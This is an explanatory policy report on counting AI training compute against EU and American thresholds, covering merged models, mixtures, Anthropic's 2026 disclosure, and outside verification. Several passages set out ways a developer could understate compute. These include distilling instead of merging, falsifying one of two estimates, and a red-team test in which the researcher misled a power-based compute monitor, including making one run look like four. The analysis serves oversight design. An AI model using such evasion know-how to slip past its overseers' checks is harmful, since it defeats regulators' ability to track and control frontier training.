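Meta produced the final pre-trained Llama 3 model by averaging checkpoints from the end of training. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the checkpoints came from the last 40 million tokens, over which Meta gradually reduced the learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters) to zero. Batches held 16 million tokens by then, so 40 million would allow fewer than three adjustments, and Meta may have meant 40 billion. Training on 40 billion tokens would have taken only 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP, about 0.3% of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B.

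*Command A* (2025), from the Canadian AI company Cohere, describes the second practice. Cohere trained a base model with 111 billion parameters and taught it to follow instructions. It then made six specialists from that model, for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual text, long documents and answering from retrieved documents. It merged the six, used the result as the starting point for six new specialists trained on preferences or scores, and merged those too. A last stage of ordinary training improved the model's style. Cohere chose the merging weights by hand, through trial and error, and found no significant improvement from methods more complicated than averaging.

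### Three totals for one merged model

Cohere's account of pre-training gives no token count, so an outsider can't calculate Command A's total. (By the rule of six, the base would have reached the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 15 trillion tokens.) A hypothetical model shows what is at stake. Suppose a base model takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and a developer trains six specialists from it with another 5 × 10^23 each, then averages them. There are three ways to count:

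- Adding every specialist's full history gives 6 × 8.5 × 10^24, or 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP.
- Counting the shared base once gives 8 × 10^24 + 6 × 5 × 10^23, or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.
- Taking only the largest constituent gives 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The first two totals are above the EU threshold and the third is below it. The second is just within the Commission's 30% margin of the third.

The first method counts the base model's training six times, although it happened only once. If Meta had averaged ten late checkpoints of Llama 3.1 405B, this method would add their histories and give about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times what the run took. The other two methods give 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, because the last checkpoint's history already includes the others.

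### What the Commission counts

When a developer merges models, the European Commission includes "the training compute used to train the combined model weights". It doesn't say how many times to count a base that the merged models share. Since the Act's threshold covers the amount of computation used, the natural reading is to count each operation once. The wording doesn't support leaving out five of the six specialists, so the hypothetical model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

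Under this rule, experiments can also count toward the total. Besides averaging checkpoints, Meta averaged models from parallel experiments with different data and settings at each stage of Llama 3's fine-tuning, over six rounds. An experiment that staff only learn from doesn't count under the guidelines, but one whose model Meta averaged into Llama 3 does. If each supervised run took the 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP that Erben and colleagues estimate, and Meta averaged four runs in every round, the runs would total 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 22% of pre-training. With one run per round, the total would be 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The number of runs and the equal size of the rounds are assumptions for illustration.

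It is less clear whether to count the compute for training runs whose models weren't selected. For its code specialist, Cohere trained several versions that differed only in their random starting conditions, and merged the best two or three. Under the Commission's reasoning on discarded synthetic data, the compute for the rejected versions would count too, but the guidelines don't apply that reasoning to models.

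A similar question is whether to count the compute used to test candidate merging weights. Cohere tracked about 500 measures of performance and calls testing the bottleneck. If each measure needed 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, testing one candidate would take 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP, about 90 million times as much as making it. The Commission exempts "purely diagnostic" evaluations, but these tests helped determine the final parameters, so they should probably count. Testing a thousand candidates would add only 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

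A developer could avoid counting most of the specialists' compute by distilling them instead of merging them, because the guidelines exclude the training of parent models used in distillation. Suppose the hypothetical base has 200 billion parameters, and the developer trains a copy of it on the specialists' probabilities for 500 billion tokens. Training the copy adds 6 × 10^23 FLOP and the specialists' forward passes add 2 × 10^23, which brings the total to 8.8 × 10^24. The resulting model now falls below the threshold, even though the developer has used more compute than it would have by merging the same six specialists.

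### A different rule for mixtures

Erben and colleagues also count a shared base once when a developer merges specialists, and add the compute unique to each. But when existing models' networks become the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, they recommend using the largest constituent's compute instead of the sum.

Their example is a mixture built from ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP. The table compares it with the other two cases.

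| Models combined | Full histories added | Each training run counted once | Largest constituent only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten late checkpoints of Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Six specialists from one base | 5.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^24 |
| Ten separately trained models | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |

Under the maximum rule, the mixture of ten would not exceed the EU threshold, which applies only above 10^25, unless the developer trained it further and counted that training. The Commission treats merging the same way as reusing existing parameters, so under its approach the mixture's total would be at least 10^26.

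Erben and colleagues argue that such a mixture mostly uses abilities its component models already had, as a group of separate models does. They acknowledge that a developer could use the rule for "hiding" compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They know of no evidence that this would become common or make training more efficient, and would reconsider the rule if developers exploited it.

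The comparison with separate models seems weak, because developers normally train a mixture further after assembling it, which changes the parameters so that the experts work together. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the study's advice on models that handle several kinds of data. If a developer combines a separately trained language model and image model, Erben and colleagues add the training compute of the two.

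Hiding compute in ten unrelated models would be expensive, and it might not work well, since their other layers would also have to fit together. A more realistic case is ten specialists trained from a common base. If the base took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and each specialist took another 10^24, the maximum rule gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP (the base plus one specialist), while counting each run once gives 1.8 × 10^25 (the base plus all ten).

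### How much merging adds

Averaging checkpoints adds little to a finished model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on a model trained on 25 trillion tokens, found that averaging checkpoints gained 2 to 4 points across 12 tests while the learning rate was constant. The gain had almost disappeared by the end of training, after Nvidia had lowered the rate. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes 22 merges of late checkpoints. The best equal-weight merge scored 77.28 on English tests, compared with 77.39 for the best single checkpoint. Some merges did slightly better in German.

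Averaging checkpoints may substitute for lowering the learning rate. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) compared a run continued at a constant rate with one continued at a falling rate, each for 250 billion tokens. Averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate run matched the falling-rate run. Both runs used the same number of operations, so there is no extra compute to count.

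Merging specialists matters more, because the finished model gains abilities from several training runs. Cohere reports that its merged model scored on average 1.8% below the specialists, with the largest drop in code. A little further training brought many scores back to the specialists' level or higher. Merging has worked less well for small models. For five specialists with 3 billion parameters each, *Essential Subspace Merging for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 45.4 for the best single merged model and 48.5 for the separate specialists.

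The largest study comes from Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They trained specialists in nine subjects, including algebra, physics and code, from base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and tested 10,866 merged models. Prediction error followed the formula

error = L + A ÷ (k + b)

where k is the number of specialists, L is the level the error approaches as k grows, A is the size of the possible improvement, and b is a small correction. Both L and A depend on the size of the base model, and larger bases gave lower errors.

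The formula follows from averaging. Each specialist equals the base model plus changes, some useful for many subjects and some specific to its own training. Averaging keeps what the changes have in common, while the random differences between them shrink as k grows. If b is zero, merging two specialists gives half of the maximum improvement over a single specialist, merging six gives 83% and merging nine gives 89%.

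This is evidence against taking the maximum, which ignores every specialist but one. It also shows that a sixth specialist helps much less than a second, although both add the same compute. Diminishing returns don't justify leaving out the sixth specialist's compute, since ordinary training has them too and people still count the second half of a training run.

Comparing merging with joint training gives a better argument for counting each run once. Wang and colleagues found that merging worked nearly as well as training one model on all the subjects together while using "negligible GPU-hours", but that description leaves out the specialists' training. In the hypothetical example, training a single model on all six specialists' data would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP after the base, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting the shared base once gives the same total for the merged model, so a developer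 can't lower its reported compute by splitting the work into six runs.

But more compute doesn't always produce a better merged model. In language experiments in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), training specialists for 2,048 steps instead of 256 raised their accuracy from 78.2% to 81.9%, but the accuracy of the merged models fell by at least 2.4% with every merging method. If the hypothetical specialists had used an eighth of the compute, the total would have been 8.4 × 10^24, below the threshold, and the merged model might have been better.

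The effect of overtraining depends on the merging method. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained specialists for between a quarter and five times the ideal length. Plain averaging gave much worse results when the specialists were overtrained, but methods that first remove some of each specialist's changes worked best when training ran well beyond the ideal length. The largest model had only 4 billion parameters, so neither study shows how much overtraining would harm a model the size of Command A.

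### How much a reused model adds

Reusing a trained model as the start of a mixture can save a lot of compute. In *Drop-Upcycling*, Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025) copied parts of a 3.7-billion-parameter model into eight experts per layer. They replaced about half of each expert's parameters with random numbers so that the experts would develop differently, then trained the mixture on 500 billion tokens. It scored 44.4 on a set of Japanese and English tests, while an identical mixture trained from scratch on the same number of tokens scored 40.1.

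They report that the reused mixture matched a dense 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 44.5, with about a quarter of the training compute. This comparison leaves out the base:

| Model | New training, FLOP | Including the base, FLOP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3.7-billion-parameter model | 2.70 × 10^22 | 2.70 × 10^22 | 38.7 |
| Mixture trained from scratch | 1.98 × 10^22 | 1.98 × 10^22 | 40.1 |
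| Mixture built from the original | 1.98 × 10^22 | 4.68 × 10^22 | 44.4 |
| Dense 13-billion-parameter model | 7.43 × 10^22 | 7.43 × 10^22 | 44.5 |

The mixture took 63% as much compute as the dense model if the base model's training is counted, and 27% if it isn't. The mixture's 4.3-point advantage over starting from scratch is good evidence for counting that training. It would make no sense to count it eight times, because all eight copies came from one run.

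Nakamura and colleagues also tested a mixture built from four different models. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter base and trained three copies further, on Japanese, English and code. The four models' feed-forward networks became the experts, and the researchers averaged all the other parameters. The result was both a mixture and a merge, so Erben and colleagues' two rules both seem to apply. With the final training included, the maximum rule gives 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and counting each run once gives 2.4 × 10^22.

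This mixture scored 38.6, against 37.4 for one made from plain copies of the base. Training the three specialists had increased the total compute by 17%. Randomising half of each plain copy raised the score to 40.3 without any specialists. The specialists' training helped a little, which supports counting it once but not counting the base's training three more times.

None of these experiments tests a mixture of ten large, separately trained models. Counting each run once could greatly overstate such a mixture's capability, but the maximum rule could understate it just as badly. Counting each run once seems the better default for both merges and mixtures, since it at least measures the operations that produced the parameters. A developer whose mixture performs poorly can still ask the Commission to exempt it from the extra duties.

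### Reconstructing a merged model's ancestry

Counting each run once requires knowing which models share a base. A developer could keep a short record of every training run, containing a digital fingerprint of the starting parameters, a fingerprint of the result, and the compute used. For every merge, it would record the fingerprints of the models and the weight given to each. An auditor could then trace the finished model through these records and add up the compute from each run.

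For Command A, this would mean at least 15 training records: the base, the instruction-following model, two sets of six specialists and the final stage. The repeated versions of the code specialist would add more. Erben and colleagues would require developers to document their chips, training time, utilisation and model design, but not the constituent models. From those documents alone, a regulator might not be able to tell whether six specialists shared a base or each had its own.

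The finished parameters don't contain this history, so an outsider can't tell from them how many merges took place. Averaging 2 and 4 gives 3, and combining that with 9, at weights of two-thirds and one-third, gives 5. Averaging 2, 4 and 9 in one step also gives 5, as do countless other sets of numbers. Cohere mentions as an advantage that its engineers can describe a merge of merges as a single merge.

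An outsider who has the suspected constituent models can compare their parameters with the merged model's to help confirm its ancestry. If the merged model is a weighted average of six known models, the outsider has to find only six weights and can check them against billions of parameters, so a wrong list of models would almost certainly fail to match. Training after the merge makes the match inexact, as it would for Command A. Even a perfect match would not show how many tokens each constituent was trained on.

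The records are hardest to obtain when different companies made the specialists. If six companies each added 5 × 10^23 FLOP to the hypothetical base, none would exceed the one-third limit for modifiers or have to publish its compute. A seventh company could then download the six models and average them using almost no compute. The merged model's total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the seventh company could not establish that unless the others had chosen to disclose their figures.

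## Anthropic's December 2026 statement: a total without a stated method

Outsiders could estimate the training compute of most of the earlier models because the developers had published parameter and token counts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps both private, but on 4 December 2026 it disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

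The disclosure came in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post mainly about another measure. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, a model's error in predicting text. Kaplan attributes the low compute totals to better algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

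Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same statement on social media that day. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that McCandlish thinks outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. McCandlish also said that publishing the figure would somewhat reduce Anthropic's competitive advantage.

McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic therefore didn't get below 10^26 by counting only pre-training, and the figure seems to cover the stages that the California and New York laws name.

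### What the statement leaves open

Anthropic didn't say which models it meant. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, lists Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 among the year's releases, along with the smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. "Most" could leave out the largest of these. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov writes that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26.

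It is also unclear where Anthropic starts counting when one release continues from another. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, releases it, and then uses another 5 × 10^25 FLOP to improve it. The improved version's total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP if the earlier training counts and 5 × 10^25 if it doesn't. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's figure as the compute for a single training run, which might mean that it excludes earlier training, but that could just be loose wording.

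Anthropic also did not say whether it counted teacher models, synthetic data or abandoned runs. 机器之心 reports Kaplan as saying that a developer still needs large amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, even if no single run exceeds 10^26. This hints that synthetic data falls outside the run, but it puts reinforcement learning outside as well, and McCandlish says the figure includes reinforcement learning.

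To see how much these choices could matter, suppose a model has 400 billion active parameters and was trained on 33.3 trillion tokens. Using the rule of six, its developer reports 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The total reaches 10^26 if the developer has left out 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of what it reported. Each row of the table adds one item to the reported figure.

| Item left out | Assumption | FLOP added | New total |
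|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Adds 14%, as for DeepSeek-V3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^25 |
| Private synthetic text | A model of the same size writes 30 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps 3 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.04 × 10^26 |
| An abandoned run | Same design, stopped a third of the way through | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.07 × 10^26 |
| Recomputation | One full extra forward pass | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.07 × 10^26 |
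| A teacher's forward passes | 1 trillion active parameters, half of the text | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.13 × 10^26 |

Every item except attention is enough by itself. The synthetic text would make up only 9% of the training tokens, compared with more than half for Phi-4. A developer could still defend the lower figure because neither American law mentions any of these activities.

The omissions matter less for a model far below the threshold. backslashN quotes Anthropic's post as saying that in many cases the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. If one of them took 3 × 10^25, the omitted compute would have to be more than twice the reported amount to put the model over the threshold. That could still happen if the model learned from a much larger one and the rule counted all of the larger model's training.

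### Why outside estimates were higher

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associated leading models with about 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article doesn't explain where the number came from, but the old growth trend gives a similar figure. Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the largest runs had kept growing four- to fivefold a year, they would have reached 1.0 × 10^27 to 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026.

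Nesov's estimate for the Opus 4 models was lower, at about 3 × 10^26, and Anthropic's statement led Nesov to revise it. The original estimate assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. The new one assumes 450 billion and 60:

- before, 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP
- after, 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Nesov had worked back partly from what the models should cost to run, which depends on how efficiently the chips generate text. If the chips are less efficient, a smaller model could have the same price. Nesov also now thinks that Anthropic trained in 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit, so the same chips would have performed fewer operations. All of these assumptions are reasonable, yet they produce totals on opposite sides of the American threshold. Epoch AI doesn't seem to have published an estimate for the 2026 Claude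 models that could help choose between them.

Sacks and Anthropic may also have had different models in mind. McCandlish said that Anthropic can't see other developers' data but believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so their leading models could be closer to 10^27. Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, is 1.5 × 10^27.

A change in how companies use compute probably also explains some of the gap. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes companies putting compute into reasoning training and experiments instead of ever larger pre-training runs. For a time, reasoning training brought comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. An estimate based on how many chips a company owns would wrongly attribute much of the compute used for experiments to the final model.

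### Discarded experiments

Those experiments can take more compute than training the models a company releases. Before a final run, a developer trains small models to compare designs, tests mixtures of data, and sometimes trains a large model that it never releases. Casper and colleagues would count this work, but both the European Commission and Erben and colleagues leave it out unless its results go directly into the finished model.

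In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of each company's spending went to final runs. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending on research compute from the companies' filings to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange, then estimated what the released models had cost to train.

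| Company | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The rest went to experiments, basic research, unreleased models and synthetic data. Some of that compute counts under the EU guidelines because they include compute used to generate private synthetic data.

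The estimates are rough. To turn operations into dollars, Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% utilisation for pre-training and $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives a utilisation of 5–20% and their appendix 1–10%. The lower range would raise the estimated cost of final runs and so increase their share. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, whose training compute Denain and Wu had to guess. Without the cost of training those models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%.

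More importantly, Denain and Wu measured spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because staff must debug failed jobs and chips sit idle between tests. If the other work at OpenAI had half the utilisation of its final runs, those runs would account for about 17.5% of the operations instead of 9.6%. The other work would still account for 4.7 operations for each one in a final run.

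At that ratio, a company whose only final run took 8 × 10^25 FLOP would have used another 3.8 × 10^26 on research. Assigning just over 5% of that research compute to the model would take its total past the American threshold of 10^26. Few models reported at 8 × 10^25 would therefore stay below the threshold under Casper and colleagues' count.

But the compute spent on experiments is a poor predictor of what a model can do. As Denain and Wu point out, a company that copies a proven design can skip most of the experiments and still get an equally capable model. Counting experiments would give the company that developed the design a much higher total than the company that copied it. Leaving experiments out seems right if the total is supposed to predict capability.

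The EU's exclusion may not last in its present form, though. It covers compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". McCandlish says that AI is starting to take over research on algorithms. If AI agents run a thousand small experiments and write the final training recipe, humans haven't learned the lessons, and the developer arguably has to count the experiments. The European Commission probably didn't intend this result, but it should decide whether to keep it.

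A regulator who cares about the pace of research could instead limit the total compute a company uses to make AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition for such a limit in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*. When an activity is hard to classify, they would rather count too much than too little, so that companies can't escape the limit by relabelling their work. This approach avoids dividing experiments between models, but it still requires someone to separate capability research from safety research and product development. Anthropic has begun to publish how it allocates its compute, as it explains in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

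### Should the American line move to 10^25?

Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. IT之家 reports that McCandlish's main reason for the lower threshold is that better algorithms account for many of the recent gains, so a threshold of 10^26 can miss very capable models. Kaplan says a company might even stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 in one training run.

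McCandlish also says that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, outside the rules. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, thinks California made a mistake by settling for a narrower law than the one he first proposed. Lowering the threshold would help in such cases only if the incident was excluded because of the model's compute, rather than because the law didn't cover that type of incident.

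Sacks objects that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models. Rules meant for the most advanced systems would then apply to developers of much weaker ones. Large companies could afford to comply more easily than small companies and independent developers, so the rules might protect the companies that are already ahead.

Given Anthropic's statement, the factor of a hundred looks too high. If training some frontier Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, those models used less than ten times the compute set by the proposed line. Sacks could still be right about other companies' leading models.

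The strength of the cost objection depends on the law's other provisions. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about pre-training, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $12 million to $56 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Anthropic's proposal, however, is for large developers. If legislators keep SB 53's revenue condition for the heaviest duties, most of the companies Sacks worries about would be exempt from them. If legislators drop that condition, or extend the lighter duties to every developer above 10^25 FLOP, the objection is much stronger.

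McCandlish says the change might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic's efficient training keeps many Claude models below the current threshold. Anthropic still has an interest in the argument, because the low compute figure makes its engineering look good and supports a policy it was already recommending. Anthropic also gave the figure without a method that others could check.

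Erben and colleagues would instead raise the EU threshold to 10^26, to keep ordinary models off the regulator's list. Anthropic is more concerned about capable models that fall below the threshold. A single number can't solve both problems. A threshold of 10^25 with a revenue condition seems the better choice for now, because inspecting some ordinary models from large companies does less harm than missing a frontier model.

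Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would also change which models' status depends on how compute is counted. A model reported at 8 × 10^25 would be far above the threshold whether or not Anthropic included synthetic data. But Llama 4 Maverick would become a borderline case in America, as it is in Europe, because its total passes 10^25 only if Behemoth's shared forward passes count.

California is already reviewing its rules. On 18 November 2026 the state published proposals for mandatory safety standards and oversight, announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). They include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The Department of Technology's separate review of the "frontier model" definition deals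 with the threshold more directly. The department must produce a new report every year, according to the state's entry for it, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, so the threshold could change more than once.

### Effective compute

Another way to deal with better algorithms is to adjust the compute figure for them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or data. Effective compute turns this around. It is the amount of compute that an older reference method would have needed to make an equally good model:

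effective compute = actual compute × efficiency gain over the reference method

If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and its methods are three times as efficient as the reference methods, the model's effective compute is 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold on effective compute would not become outdated as methods improve, and it would cover efficient models that a threshold on raw FLOP misses.

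The efficiency gain is hard to measure because it depends on what "equally good" means. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025), a post on the Alignment Forum, gives rough guesses of somewhat under threefold a year when models are compared by prediction error, and about 4.5-fold when they are compared by performance on useful tasks. Over two years, threefold annual growth compounds to ninefold, and 4.5-fold growth to about 20-fold. The model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP would then have an effective compute of 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP by the first measure and 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP by the second.

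The two measures can rank models differently, so no fixed formula could convert one into the other. In the data that 机器之心 reproduces, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pre-training loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902), so by that measure it had more effective compute. But o3 had far more reinforcement learning and scored 149 on Anthropic's index of capability tests, while GPT-4.5 scored 137. The evaluation group METR found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in earlier years, but that capability scores had not sped up to match.

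The gain also depends on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense one at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. Experiments have found the same pattern. In a comparison described in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, was about 6 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. Extrapolating to the scale of the first transformers gave 91 times.

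A regulator who measured the gain at 10^15 FLOP and applied it to those first transformers would have underestimated their effective compute by a factor of 15. Measuring the gain at full scale would mean training a large model by the old method just for comparison. In practice, developers would have to extrapolate from smaller runs, and two honest teams could get very different answers.

Effective compute might also be easy to under-report. Kaplan warns that developers could make their pre-training loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how they lower the learning rate at the end of the run, because customers don't pay for low loss. If effective compute were based on loss, this would reduce it too. Basing it on capability tests would make under-reporting harder, since a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. But a regulator with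 reliable capability scores could set the threshold on those and would have little need to convert them into FLOP.

Effective compute also fits badly with California's preference for simple, verifiable definitions in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. To check an effective compute figure, an outsider would need the same records as for raw compute, plus the developer's private experiments on how much its algorithms had improved.

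## Checking a reported total from outside

Anthropic didn't publish the model sizes, token counts or chip-hours behind its figure, so outsiders can't recalculate it. In 2026, a researcher tested whether a verifier could estimate training compute without any of these, from the chips' power use and other signals measured while they ran. For ordinary training runs, the best version of the estimator had a median error of 10.4%. When the researcher tried to mislead the estimator, the most effective approach raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low.

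### Estimating operations from electricity

The experiment used a machine with two Nvidia V100s, an older chip that companies once used to train leading models. The verifier could read the machine's signals but couldn't see the code. The researcher ran standard language-model designs on random tokens. The models learned nothing useful, but the chips did the same kind of arithmetic as in real training. A separate program calculated the true number of operations from the size of every multiplication.

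The basic formula is

operations ≈ (energy used − energy spent on other things) ÷ energy per operation

The other things include idle power, the fixed overhead of running any job, and moving data within and between the chips. The researcher found the constants by fitting the formula to runs with known totals.

The researcher started with 91 model designs, dropped three that kept the chips busy less than 80% of the time, and ran each of the other 88 ten times. The researcher then used a random two-thirds of the designs to fit the constants and the rest to test the estimates, and repeated this with 200 different random splits.

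The formula had a median error of 15.1% with power, memory activity and traffic between the chips, and 12.9% with power alone. A small neural network that used all three signals reduced the error to 10.4%. The result for power alone is encouraging because a verifier could install electricity meters without connecting anything to a developer's network.

With a median error of 10.4%, about half of the estimates were off by more than that. The errors might not average out over a long training run, because a developer normally uses one design throughout and the estimator could be wrong in the same direction every day.

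The researcher then played a developer who wanted a run to look smaller. The run could use up to twice the chip time of an honest run with the same number of operations, but the researcher could not tamper with the readings. Some attempts changed how the chips scheduled the work and others used unusual settings, but most made little difference to the estimate. One caused the monitor to record a single run as four, so a verifier would also need a way to recognise jobs that belong together. The neural network was the most accurate estimator for honest runs but also the easiest to mislead, probably because it relied on patterns that held only for the kinds of runs it was trained on.

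An estimate that is 41% too low would turn a true total of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP into 9.4 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. With an error of 10.4%, the largest total that could appear below the threshold is about 1.1 × 10^25.

### From two chips to a data centre

Two V100s would need almost 1,300 years to do 10^25 operations, even at their advertised 16-bit peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s each. Large training runs use thousands of chips, and developers split one model across many of them. In the experiment, each chip held a complete copy of the model, so communication between chips was much simpler.

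All the test runs also used 16-bit arithmetic. An 8-bit operation normally takes less energy, so constants fitted to 16-bit runs would underestimate the total for a model trained with 8-bit arithmetic, such as DeepSeek-V3. A verifier would need to know the precision or find a way to detect it.

Fitting the constants is another difficulty, because it took dozens of runs with known totals. In a data centre, the developer would have to let the verifier run test jobs on the same type of chip. The verifier would also need readings that the developer couldn't alter. The experiment took its readings from the chips' own sensors and monitoring software, and its rules excluded interference.

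The same person designed the estimator and tried to mislead it, so an independent team might find weaknesses that this test missed. The researcher thinks a real system would need several kinds of checks because each has gaps. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a post about agreements between rival countries, similarly predicts that checking only aggregate figures such as total training FLOP won't be enough.

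### Comparing the developer's two estimates

A regulator can make a simpler check without any equipment, by comparing the architecture-based and hardware-based estimates that Erben and colleagues want every developer to submit.

Across 23 models, they found that the two estimates differed by an average factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite an earlier finding that the methods differ by at most a factor of two, but the new figures don't seem to fit that limit. If each ratio is the larger estimate divided by the smaller, and every ratio lies between 1 and 2, an average of 1.4 allows a standard deviation of at most about 0.5. So at least one of the 23 pairs probably differed by more than a factor of two.

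Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. The table applies this test to a model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming that the developer's architecture-based estimate is false and its hardware-based estimate is accurate.

| True total, FLOP | Within the EU's 30% margin? | What the comparison could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.17 × 10^25 | Yes | Nothing, since an honest developer could report the same figure |
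| 1.17 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^25 | No | A gap of up to twofold, which honest estimates can also have |
| 1.8 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 | No | A gap large enough to justify asking for more records |
| Above 9 × 10^25 | No | A gap of more than tenfold |

The comparison would expose a developer that reported a tenth of its compute or less, but probably not one that reported two-thirds. This is a serious weakness for models near the threshold, where a developer has the most to gain from a small reduction in the reported total.

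Comparing a developer's two estimates is a useful check only if the estimates are independent. A developer that falsifies both can make them agree. Even honest estimates may share an error if both use the same count of operations per token, as with DeepSeek-V3. The comparison also won't reveal private synthetic data that the developer left out of both estimates.

Erben and colleagues are inconsistent about whether to use the geometric or harmonic mean, and the choice also matters more when one estimate is false. Suppose both estimates should be 1.45 × 10^25, but the developer halves one of them to 7.25 × 10^24. The geometric mean is then 1.03 × 10^25, still above the EU threshold, while the harmonic mean is 9.7 × 10^24, below it. The geometric mean is therefore the better choice, though the developer could still get below the threshold by understating one estimate further.

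### Records from cloud companies

A more independent check needs evidence from someone other than the developer. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) writes that an auditor has to confirm both that the compute it can see went where the company claims and that the company is not hiding other compute.

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google can help check a reported total. Their billing records already show which chips each customer rents and for how long. Many also monitor how busy the chips are and how much data moves between them. A customer that rents tens of thousands of connected chips for several weeks is probably training a large model.

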